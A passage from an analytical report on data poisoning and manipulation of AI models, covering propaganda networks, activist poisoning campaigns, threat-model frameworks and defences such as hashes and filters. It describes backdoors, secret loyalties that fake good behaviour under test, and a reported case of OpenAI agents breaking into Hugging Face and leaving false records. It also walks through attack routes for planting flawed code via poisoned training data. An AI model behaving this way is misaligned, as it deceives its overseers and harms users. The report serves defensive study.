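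Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also both contribute, because a propagandist's pages are most likely to be retrieved on subjects that nobody else has written about. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network republishes pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them, and that an operator exploiting data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. This is a fair argument against careful targeting, but a network that republishes indiscriminately will fill some voids without targeting them, and an operator could be counting on that.

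### Later tests of chatbots

In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published a test of four chatbots in five European languages. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that 18% of the 300 answers cited Russian state media or other sources attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network.

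A count of links to known propaganda sites can miss propaganda that appears elsewhere. In ISD's test, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. In *SWARM* (2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist of propaganda outlets missed most of the documents supporting Russian narratives, because mainstream sites carried those narratives too. The two links to Pravda in ISD's test are therefore good evidence that the network had little direct presence there, but they don't show that its stories were also rare.

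In a broader comparison in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested the six most widely used chatbots in the United States on 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, asking a neutral and a leading question about each. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had actually shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false narrative about three quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That is probably true, but it matters less when an attacker chooses rare subjects on purpose.

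| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims in three wordings, ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions on Kremlin claims, four chatbots | 5% supported the claim and 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions on the war in Ukraine in five languages, four chatbots | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources, with two links to Pravda |
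| NPR, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims in two wordings, six chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |

These percentages don't form a trend, because the tests counted different things. NewsGuard's regular audits are more consistent, although they cover false news claims of every kind. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, which NewsGuard attributes to the spread of live web search. Among the questions they answered, the rate of false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the overall increase came from answering more questions. By January 2026, the rate for 11 chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False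 Claim Monitor* (2026).

### Learned in training or found by search?

A chatbot with web access can repeat a false claim either because it just found the claim in a search or because the model learned it in training. The difference matters to the company fixing the problem, because it can block a website from search results within minutes, but that doesn't change what the model has already learned. Most of the tests above used chatbots with live search and can't distinguish between the two causes.

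Wikipedia is one way the network's material could get into training data. Hershkovitz reports more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language editions, about four fifths of them in Russian and Ukrainian. Edits had also changed the substance of some articles, for example by describing the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an "internal conflict". The evidence consists of links, edited articles and chatbot answers, with no test of what any model learned in training, so it doesn't establish Hershkovitz's conclusion that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data".

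The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for such evidence in Common Crawl. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes crawling easy by publishing a list of its pages, although ordinary news sites do this too.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages, because the knowledge of the model it used ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The model was the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, without chat training. DFRLab tested older propaganda instead, giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text.

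The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The same method did not get the model to reproduce text from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out. The model may also have learned some of their claims without memorising the wording, which this method would not detect.

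Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, accidentally kept most of its articles out of Common Crawl's archive. Its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archive saved empty pages. The model did reproduce a press release about a Chinese state television documentary, but press releases appear on many sites, so it could have learned this one elsewhere.

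DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy is too confident. A monthly Common Crawl release has about 2 billion items, so 40,000 pages would make up 0.002% of one release even if all of them were included. Graf and colleagues used 50 times that share to shift models' preferences between two rivals, and post-training removed most of the effect. The prediction is more plausible for obscure subjects, where the Pravda network may have published much of the existing text.

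There is better evidence that ordinary state media affect models through training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, conclude from six studies that government control of the media already influences models' output in this way. In two of the studies, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. Messing, a co-author, notes that the team ran these audits in 2023 and 2024. In a follow-up, newer models were considerably better at completing phrases from state-coordinated media, so the problem apparently persists.

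State media have more influence where other sources are scarce. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compared 118 million state media articles with web data for language models and found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the data in Uyghur. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found a similar pattern in live search, where state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of AI systems' citations of a country's media when the question was in that country's language and 6.0% when it was in English. English-only tests, including NPR's, may underestimate state media's influence on answers in other languages.

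Governments publish most of this material to influence people, so the best evidence that propaganda affects models in training comes from material that was probably not aimed at models. By the test above, publishing it is an information operation with a side effect on AI. But Waight and colleagues warn that this side effect gives governments a new reason to control their media. A ministry that expanded its newspapers to change chatbots' answers would be conducting an information operation and an attack on AI data at the same time.

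### Activists who poison on purpose

Some campaigns openly aim to damage AI. The organisers of Poison Fountain, the campaign to hide faulty code in web pages, call machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" on their website and say they want to damage it. Landymore reports that an anonymous member said the participants work for major US AI companies and described the project as a weapon, arguing that regulation can no longer stop the technology.

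Poison Fountain is hardly an information operation, because its organisers want models to write worse code and don't need anyone to believe anything false. Nobody has shown that the campaign has affected a model. To do so, it would have to get a lot of bad code past AI developers' filters. Developers also train models on coding tasks with automatic tests, which would tend to correct habits that make code fail.

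A Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI has had more visible success. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls the group r/poison, while Reddit's spokesperson calls it r/poisonai. The group gained 46,000 followers within about seven months. In June 2026, members posted a false story that President Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. For a time, when asked whether Trump was dead, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary gave a date and cause of death.

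The original post was an obvious joke. It gave the vice president's age as 205 and cited an article written in crayon on a colouring sheet. The search summary repeated only the false claim of a death, so its readers had less reason to doubt the story than people who saw the post. Reddit took no action against the community because it considered the posts clearly satirical.

The summary has since been corrected, and AdNews doesn't report how many people saw it. The mistake almost certainly came from live search, because the posts were recent and the product summarises search results. The incident shows that a group of volunteers with ordinary accounts can briefly corrupt one search product's answer to a question, but not that they changed a model.

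Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such groups do much the same thing as companies that optimise their websites for AI search. The technique may be the same, but a company that publishes accurate information in a form chatbots can easily use isn't deceiving anyone. The comparison fits better when a company makes false claims or hides its instructions to the chatbot.

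### Ghostwriter and stories planted on hacked news sites

Unlike these campaigns, Ghostwriter needed to break into systems. The security firm FireEye named the campaign in July 2020 and traced it back to at least March 2017. It mainly targeted people in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland with false stories that were usually meant to discredit NATO. In several cases, intruders broke into the publishing systems of real news sites and posted invented articles. The operators then promoted the stories through fake personas and emails that appeared to come from someone else.

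In April 2020, for example, intruders posted a forged letter on the website of Poland's War Studies University. The letter, purportedly from the university's commander, urged Polish soldiers to resist an American occupation. The security firm Mandiant linked the hackers to Belarus in 2021, while the European Union said some of its members associated the campaign with Russia.

The operators could have published the same text on their own website, but breaking in gave them the reputation of a source that readers already trusted. This information operation involved a prior intrusion into a publisher with no connection to any AI company.

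An intrusion that plants a false article on a legitimate news site could also corrupt an AI system in two ways. A chatbot with live search might find the article while it was online and treat it as reliable because of where it appeared. A crawler might also copy the article into an archive that developers later use for training. A blocklist of propaganda sites would stop neither, because it would not include the news site.

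Getting a false story into training data is hard because editors may remove it before a crawler copies it. If an archive's crawler visits a page at one random moment in a 30-day month, and the editors remove the story after six hours, the chance that the crawler copies it is 6 in 720, or less than 1%. Copies on other websites would raise the odds, because the editors can't remove them.

Ghostwriter's operators needed people to notice their stories, so editors soon noticed them too. An intruder who mainly wanted to poison a model would probably behave differently. They could change a few sentences in old articles that nobody at the newspaper rereads, and the changes might stay online through many crawls. That would make the edits more effective than conspicuous stories at corrupting training data, though they would be poor propaganda.

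There appears to be no public evidence that a Ghostwriter story entered a model's training data or changed a model's answers. Researchers could look for such evidence with DFRLab's method, by searching Common Crawl for copies of the hacked pages from the days when the false versions were online and then checking whether a model can continue the text. Finding a story in the archive would show only that developers could have trained on it. If a model could also continue the forged text, that would be strong evidence that its training data included a story planted through a break-in at a newspaper.

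## How are threat models for model integrity structured?

A threat model is a structured statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can access and what they know. It usually also covers the stage at which they would attack and the harm that would follow. It helps a developer decide where to focus its defenses, since a forged newspaper article, a stolen password and a dishonest engineer can all lead to a corrupted model, and no developer can guard equally well against all of them.

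Suppose an intelligence service (actor) wants a coding assistant to write exploitable code for one bank and normal code for everyone else (goal). The service can post code in public repositories (access). It knows the bank's naming conventions from code the bank has published, but not how the assistant's developer filters its data (knowledge). The poisoned code would enter during pre-training (stage), and the bank would run payment software with flaws that the service can exploit (consequence). Changing one part often changes others. For example, if the service recruited someone at the developer, it could poison post-training data instead and would know more about the filters.

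Three published works treat these parts differently. Two are general catalogues from which a company can build its own threat model: the NIST terminology by Vassilev and colleagues, and *ATLAS* (2026), which lists attacks on AI systems and is published by the American non-profit MITRE. The third, the report by Banerjee and Aarne, is a threat model for one setting, the most advanced general-purpose models.

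| Part | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Any attacker | Any attacker | States, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorists |
| Goal | To break availability, integrity or privacy, or to misuse a generative model | To steal from, disrupt or manipulate an AI system | To sabotage a model or subvert it |
| Access | What the attacker controls | How the attacker gets in and moves around | Whether the attack needs inside access |
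| Knowledge | Full, partial or minimal | What the attacker finds out before and after getting in | Mainly what insiders know |
| Stage | Training or deployment | Sixteen steps of an attack | Mainly pre-training or post-training |
| Consequence | Which property of the system fails | Damage to the system, its data or its owner | Damage to national security |

### What an attacker controls

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which classifies or estimates things, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They list six capabilities an attacker might have against a predictive system. A spam filter that learns from users' reports can illustrate all six.

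| Capability | Example with a spam filter | Also listed for generative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Adding messages that the filter will learn from | Yes |
| Model control | Changing the stored ratio for a phrase | Yes |
| Testing data control | Choosing the words of a new message that the filter will judge | No |
| Label limit | Sending messages without being able to mark them safe | No |
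| Source code control | Altering the program that calculates the ratios | No |
| Query access | Sending test messages to see which get through | Yes |

Unlike the other entries, "label limit" describes something the attacker can't do. For generative AI there are only four attacker capabilities, and the one missing from the table is resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read during use. An attacker who poisons a retrieval index has this capability.

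Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the research literature on predictive AI that require control of both training and testing data. The attacker has to put the trigger into training examples and later into an input, as the spammer did with "blue orchid invoice".

The rule has exceptions. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a backdoor by controlling the source code, particularly when a company pays someone else to train its model. The attacker also doesn't need to control the input if the trigger occurs in it naturally, as the bank's naming conventions do.

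A secret phrase would be easier to hide, but someone would have to insert it into the bank's code. Banerjee and Aarne consider this option in their 2028 scenario, where Chinese intelligence has insiders at tens to hundreds of Western companies and agencies who could insert a phrase into chosen files. They also suggest a backdoor that needs two triggers together, such as American-looking code and the name of a particular company, so that it stays dormant in the developer's tests. Some triggers therefore require access to a second organisation, and a threat model that covers only the developer would leave this out.

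Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, which avoids repeating a large body of existing work. Their NIST list therefore shows what an attacker controls but not how the attacker gained that control. A company that relied on the list alone could describe every kind of poisoning and still overlook the stolen password that made one possible. Vassilev and colleagues recognise this problem and cite studies suggesting that companies should secure data, models, software, networks and storage together.

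The NIST terminology has the same gap in how it treats attackers' knowledge. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to query it, and "grey-box" attackers fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. This view is sensible for outsiders, but an intruder who can read a developer's files may have close to white-box knowledge. Whether a developer should plan for such an attacker depends partly on how likely a break-in is, which the terminology doesn't cover.

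### How MITRE brings intrusion back in

ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how hackers behave, is one of the traditional taxonomies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version covers 182 groups and 61 campaigns. ATT&CK is organized into tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as using a stolen password. ATLAS adapts the same structure to AI.

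Version 2026.07 of ATLAS has 16 tactics, in this order: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, AI model access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defense evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, AI attack staging, command and control, exfiltration and impact. Only AI model access and AI attack staging are specific to AI. The other 14 also apply to ordinary computer intrusions.

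If the intelligence service broke into the developer of the coding assistant, it might use six of these tactics. It would read the developer's research papers (reconnaissance) and log in with an engineer's stolen password (initial access). It would then find the training data (discovery), move to the system that stores it (lateral movement) and add poisoned code to the dataset (persistence). Months later, it would exploit the flaws in the bank's software (impact). The steps don't have to follow MITRE's order, in which persistence comes before discovery.

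The public route is much shorter. The service studies the bank's code, opens accounts on a code-hosting site, publishes poisoned code and waits. MITRE classifies both opening accounts and publishing poisoned datasets as resource development, the second tactic, which comes before initial access. An attacker can therefore go from resource development to the last tactic without entering anyone's system.

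MITRE has a separate technique called "Training Data Poisoning", which it classifies under persistence. In ordinary hacking, persistence means keeping access to a system after a restart or a change of passwords. Poisoning is similar in that the model can still write flawed code after the developer has locked the intruder out. The classification makes less sense when the attacker never had access.

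An older version of this entry, preserved in MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, mentioned poisoning "after the adversary gains Initial Access to the system". The July 2026 version changes this to "after gaining access to a training pipeline", which is better because it also fits an employee who had access from the start.

"Initial access" is broader than intrusion, however. MITRE says attackers may gain it by compromising the AI supply chain, including the labels that an outside contractor adds to a private dataset. A developer may download a poisoned dataset without the attacker ever entering the developer's network. Counting the techniques under initial access would therefore overstate how many attacks require breaking into that network.

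### How established are the techniques?

MITRE labels each technique in ATLAS as feasible, demonstrated or realized. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets users sort techniques by this label and a move to monthly releases. One phase of the project, which ended with the April 2026 updates, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, so a threat model copied from ATLAS can soon be out of date.

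In the July version, training data poisoning is labeled "realized", while buying expired domains to replace data and poisoning a model's weights are both labeled "demonstrated". The labels help set priorities but cover very different attacks. Training data poisoning includes both shifting a spam filter and planting a backdoor in a language model, so the "realized" label is not evidence that anyone has planted such a backdoor outside a laboratory.

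Sources can also disagree about which attacks have actually happened. The security firm Trend Micro contributed a case study about container registries, which store packaged software that may include AI models. The firm found more than 8,000 exposed registries, 70% of which allowed write access, and 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited. Trend Micro says the case study was based on a real-world attack, but MITRE labels the registry technique "demonstrated". The exposed registries are good evidence that attackers have opportunities, but much weaker evidence of how often they use them.

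In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) rated both ATLAS and the NIST terminology as only partly covering supply chains, and said that ATLAS did not cover systems with several agents and tools. MITRE has since added entries on poisoned agent tools, so the criticism about agents and tools is at least partly out of date. Cisco sells security products and gave its own framework full marks in all seven categories, which is a reason to treat the ratings as a vendor's opinion.

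### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne classify attacks by their effect on the model. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve the attacker, and they describe three forms of it: ideological bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties.

Banerjee and Aarne consider ideological bias the least worrying because it appears all the time, so evaluators can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions. This is a little optimistic, because evaluators who test only in English can miss bias that appears in other languages. They acknowledge that removing bias is harder than finding it, because developers struggle to trace it to particular training examples, further training may hide only the obvious part, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

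A basic backdoor is harder to find because it activates only in response to a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain marking, and then fails to engage the target. The coding assistant that writes flawed code only for one bank also fits this category.

A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger to look for ways to advance the attacker's interests, and it would adapt its behaviour to avoid detection. An assistant with such a loyalty might infer on its own which customers matter to the intelligence service, and write good code whenever it detected signs of a test. Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat.

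Backdoors and secret loyalties differ mainly in the model's abilities. Banerjee and Aarne think the same poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias could cause a more capable one to scheme. A threat model can therefore go out of date even if the attackers and their methods stay the same. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether poisoned web pages could create a secret loyalty, because that may require precise changes that an outsider can't control. If it does require them, the threat of secret loyalties, the most serious form of subversion, would come mainly from insiders and intruders.

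Banerjee and Aarne thought models could not yet scheme on someone else's behalf. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed part of this ability by working together and leaving some false records. Nobody had planted their goal, so the incident is evidence about what models can do, but not about whether an attacker can choose whom they work for.

Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely, for now, to spend heavily on sabotage that is easy to notice. They expect this to change if AI becomes central to weapons, because states have sabotaged important technology before, as in the Stuxnet attack on a nuclear programme. Their argument leaves out people with a grudge, who need no strategic reason for sabotage. In 2024, a ByteDance intern disrupted a model's training, and this can be explained without an arms race.

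### Which attackers to plan for

Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers. States have money, trained teams and stocks of undisclosed software flaws, and they have attacked important technology before. They also have reasons for restraint, since an attack traced to them harms their diplomatic relations, and a state may not want to use up a rare software flaw on a minor target.

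Insiders come next, as moderately likely attackers. The threat of prison deters them, but they already have access and know where monitoring is weak. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who might use a sudden breakthrough to make a powerful model loyal to themselves, and about junior engineers, whose hands-on work with data and weights attracts less attention.

They also rate terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed, because limited money and skill would restrict them to crude methods such as poisoning public datasets. They don't assign a likelihood to misaligned AI agents, but expect them to become capable of such attacks soon. The ranking is based on motives, resources and past behaviour, not on estimates of how often attacks occur, so it is best read as informed judgement.

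The categories overlap, since an employee recruited by a foreign service is both an insider and part of a state's operation. The profiles can also mislead if read too literally, because a capable attacker can always use a simple method. The summary table lists public dataset poisoning only for terrorists, and lists network intrusion, recruitment, supply chain compromise and social engineering for states. Yet in the scenario that opens the same report, a state's operatives post poisoned code in public repositories.

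Banerjee and Aarne's four groups of attackers are spies, employees, terrorists and rogue agents. Pliny the Liberator, whom Banerjee and Aarne cite as a real attacker, fits none of these groups. Neither do the activists behind Poison Fountain or the Reddit group that posts false stories for AI systems to repeat.

### Are criminals right to stay away?

Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals out of their threat model. They argue that corrupting a model takes a lot of skill and pays little compared with ransomware, data theft or stealing the model's weights.

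The paper considers one way an attacker could profit. If investment funds relied on language models for analysis, an attacker could poison a model to favour certain shares, buy those shares and sell them after the funds had pushed up the price. But the attacker couldn't predict how much the model would influence real trades, would have to time the purchases around the model's release, and might attract the attention of regulators. Simpler financial crimes would usually be a better use of the same skills.

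The events of 2026 mostly support this reasoning for attacks on training. There is no public report that the thieves who put malware in Microsoft's packages altered a model, although the lack of a report is only weak support.

Ordinary businesses have tried to plant recommendations in the memories of deployed AI assistants to attract customers, and the method took almost no skill. A company that runs an assistant should therefore include people seeking profit in its threat model, even if a developer of frontier models has less reason to expect them to attack its training data.

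Criminals who don't want to poison data themselves can also enable an attack by selling stolen access to others. A threat model may therefore list the person who breaks in and the person who corrupts the data in different rows.

### Comparing a public route with a break-in

None of the three works provides a way to compare routes, but a developer can make a rough comparison by multiplying the chances of success at each step:

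chance of success = access × survives filters × learned × undetected

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The figures below are invented to show the method. They describe the intelligence service's two options for making the coding assistant write flawed code for the bank.

| Step | Posting code publicly | Breaking into the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gains the access it needs | 1 | 0.05 |
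| Enough poison survives filtering and selection | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The model learns the behaviour | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nobody detects it before it does harm | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All four steps succeed | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Anyone can open an account and post code, so access is no obstacle on the public route, but the filters stop most attempts. An intruder can read the filters and place examples where the model will learn most from them. The last figure is lower for the break-in because the developer could discover either the poison or the intruder.

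With these figures, the public route is slightly more likely to succeed than the break-in, at 2.4% against 1.9%. Once inside, the intruder has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384 chance of completing the attack, so the two routes are equally likely to succeed when the chance of getting in is 0.024 / 0.384 = 0.0625, or 6.25%. Above that, the break-in is more likely to succeed.

This threshold depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. It would fall to 1.25% if the chance of surviving the filters on the public route were 0.02, and rise to almost 19% if that chance were 0.3. In this calculation, better filters also make the public route less attractive, which gives an attacker who can use either route more reason to break in.

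An attacker may be able to try both routes. The service could try to break in and, if that failed, post its code publicly. If the failed attempt didn't alert the developer, the service's overall chance of success would be 0.0192 + 0.95 × 0.024, or 4.2%, which is higher than for either route alone.

The attacker could break in only to read the filters, then post suitable code from an ordinary account, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario. Suppose reading the filters raises the chance of getting code past them from 0.1 to 0.8, the chance that the model learns from the code stays at 0.3, and the chance of remaining undetected falls to 0.6. A successful break-in raises the overall chance of success from 2.4% to 14.4%. If the attacker still has only a 5% chance of getting in, and posts code without having read the filters when the break-in fails, the total chance is 3.0%. The attack doesn't require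 an intrusion, but an intrusion makes it more likely to succeed.

An attacker may do better to choose a route that is less likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of getting in rose to 10%, which would give the break-in a 3.8% chance of success, 1.44 percentage points more than public posting. If success were worth $10 million to the service, the advantage would be worth $144,000. A service that expected to spend more than that on the break-in, or feared the consequences of getting caught, would still do better to post code publicly.

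### How AI-assisted hacking could change the comparison

In the example, the break-in becomes the better route once the chance of getting in rises from 5% to 6.25%, so even a modest improvement in hacking could matter. Writing about terrorist groups, Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to let many moderately skilled attackers do what once took a state's resources. They call this a shift towards "quantity over quality".

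The July 2026 incident is the clearest sign that AI agents can break into well-defended companies. It doesn't show how likely an outside attacker is to reach a developer's training data, because hundreds of agents took part and they began inside OpenAI's own systems. Some break-ins hardly need AI. An attacker who finds a registry that lets strangers replace its files already has write access, and AI would mainly help find such misconfigurations sooner.

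If AI raised the chance of getting in to 20% and changed nothing else, the break-in would succeed 7.7% of the time, more than three times as often as public posting. But AI would probably change the other figures. Attackers can use it to write poisoned code that looks ordinary. If this doubled the chance that publicly posted code survived the filters, public posting would succeed 4.8% of the time and the threshold would rise to 12.5%. Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws before attackers do and to notice unusual logins. AI makes break-ins more effective relative to public posting only if it improves attackers' access by more than it improves public poisoning and the developer's security.

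Easier hacking would also give the intelligence service a third option, breaking into the bank directly. If AI made the bank as easy to enter as the developer, corrupting the bank's coding assistant would be a slow and uncertain way to reach the same target. Corrupting the assistant would make more sense as an attack on thousands of the developer's customers at once. That reach attracts the operatives in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, who had spent years breaking into one system at a time.

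## Which defences stop which route of attack?

Most defences block only some routes of attack. A company that keeps every intruder off its servers can still train on poisoned text from a public website, and someone who steals an engineer's password may be able to replace the finished model no matter how well the company filters its text.

| Route | Main defences | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
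| Poisoned pages and posts on the public web | Filters, and checks against several sources | Well-written text that resembles everything around it |
| Pictures replaced after a dataset's release | Hashes published with the dataset | Pictures that were already bad when the maintainers listed them |
| A corrupted dataset or model from a supplier | Signatures, provenance records and scans of the finished model | Files that the supplier signed without noticing the corruption |
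| An insider | Approval by a second person, and logs that nobody can edit | Changes that look like ordinary work, or that two people agree to make |
| An intruder in the developer's network | Access controls, hashes and logs | Changes made with stolen keys, and the use of anything the intruder read |
| Prompts, documents and memories in a deployed system | Access controls, saved versions and limits on what the system may do | False documents and memories that arrive through normal use |

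### What a hash can show

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches a given hash. If a company records a dataset's hash today and computes it again before training next month, a different result means the file has changed.

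A matching hash shows only that the dataset hasn't changed since the company recorded the hash. If the dataset already contained poison at that point, the hash will still match. Someone who can edit both the dataset and the recorded hash can also hide a later change, so the company should keep the record where the dataset's editors can't alter it.

A digital signature links a file's hash to the signer. The signer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder approved this exact file. An attacker who steals the secret key can sign a poisoned file that passes the same check.

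Hashes work well against split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures that a dataset lists there. The dataset's maintainers publish a hash for each picture, and the downloader discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. The attacker can still remove pictures but can't replace them.

Hash checks also reject harmless pictures, because websites often resize or compress their images, which changes the hash even if nobody can see a difference. If site owners had done this to 10% of LAION-400M's 408 million pictures, a downloader who checked the hashes would throw away about 41 million of them, roughly a thousand times as many as the 40,800 that an attacker could have replaced for $60. A developer who doubts that anyone is attacking the dataset may prefer to skip the check.

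### Joint advice from six government agencies

Much of the official advice on these measures is in *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with five other agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. It covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (a gradual change in a system's inputs that needs no attacker). It also recommends ten general controls, grouped here by purpose.

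| Purpose | Controls |
|---|---|
| Judging data before use | Reliable sources and provenance records |
| Protecting data the organisation already holds | Hashes, digital signatures, trusted computing systems, access controls, encryption and secure storage |
| Keeping personal or secret data private | Privacy-preserving techniques and secure deletion |
| Finding remaining weaknesses | Regular risk assessments |

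The six controls for protecting stored data mostly defend against an intruder or insider who tries to reach it. Of the ten recommendations, only the advice on sources and provenance directly addresses poisoned data that an outsider published before the organisation collected it.

The NSA and other agencies give separate advice for public data. Attackers can time an edit to Wikipedia because its software copies articles in a predictable order, so the agencies recommend a random order or a freeze on edits long enough for review. If copying takes 24 hours in a random order and editors remove a false edit after one hour, the edit has only about a 1 in 24 chance (4%) of being copied.

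A developer can't use a hash to check an ordinary web crawl, because there is no approved original to compare it with. Honest pages also change so much that a large change isn't suspicious. The agencies suggest looking for consensus, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack more expensive, but many websites may repeat a single source. Such a test could accept a false claim repeated across the several hundred sites of the Pravda network, and it would reject an accurate report that appeared only in one local newspaper.

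Two other recommendations look weaker. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. The agencies say this works only if there are few poisoned examples, and the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, published five months later, casts doubt on it even then. The other is to treat slow changes in a system's performance as probable drift and abrupt ones as a probable attack, which may catch crude sabotage but not a dormant backdoor.

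The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data, but a supplier that has not noticed poisoned data can honestly sign such a certificate. Later US government advice puts more weight on independent testing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a dedicated team or certification body test AI models before critical systems use them.

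### Approvals, logs and provenance records

Access controls limit what an attacker can do with a stolen password, but an insider's own password already gives the access an attack needs. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that more than one person approve each change to a training dataset and each release of a model. They also recommend storage that lets people add records but never overwrite them. Under the approval rule, a dishonest engineer needs an accomplice or has to make the change look normal enough for a colleague to approve. The rule helps less against an executive who can put pressure on the colleague.

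The filters need protection too. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving each stage of filtering to a separate team, so that no single insider understands all of it. They acknowledge that this slows the work, could produce worse filters and concentrates power in the few people who do know the whole system. A simpler measure is to plant known malicious documents and check whether the filter removes them. If it stops removing them, someone may have weakened or replaced it. An attacker who knows which documents were planted can evade this check by making sure the filter still catches them.

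A provenance record lists where each item came from, when the developer collected it and how they changed it. For synthetic text, it should also include which model wrote the text, because a model can pass on a preference through answers that never mention the preference.

A poisoned document can have an accurate provenance record, because a crawler may really have collected the page from the listed address on the listed date. NSA makes a similar point about content credentials, signed labels that show a media file's origin and edits but not whether its content is true. Provenance records are more useful once someone has found a bad document, because the developer can then look up everything else from the same account, website or contractor and list the models that trained on it.

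### Filtering poison that looks like ordinary text

The NSA recommends anomaly detection, which removes items that differ statistically from the rest of the data. This can catch random characters and strange formatting, but not poison that reads like ordinary text. The agencies describe filtering at this scale as "a best-effort endeavor" and do not prescribe a method.

An attack would be hard to detect even with a very accurate filter. Suppose a dataset has 250 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 2.5 million documents, only one in 10,000 of them poisoned. Deleting them all would leave two or three poisoned documents, probably too few to matter, but a developer who wanted to know whether anyone was attacking would have to search through the 2.5 million.

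The 99% figure is also too high for an attack that the filter's makers have never seen. If the filter looks for gibberish and the attacker writes plausible advice, it may catch almost nothing. A stricter filter discards more useful text, and some subjects lose more than others. One that flags commands and passwords, for example, will discard a lot of good writing about computer security.

Developers may do better by looking for the samples behind a particular harm than for every kind of poison. Banerjee and Aarne think samples that cause a known bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, should be easier to find, but they consider this an open research problem. Finding them would be hardest for backdoors that a model infers from many harmless facts, because no single sample shows the behaviour.

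### What the TrojAI programme found

A scan of the finished model doesn't depend on how the attacker got in, and the customer can run it without seeing the training data. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years testing this approach in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020.

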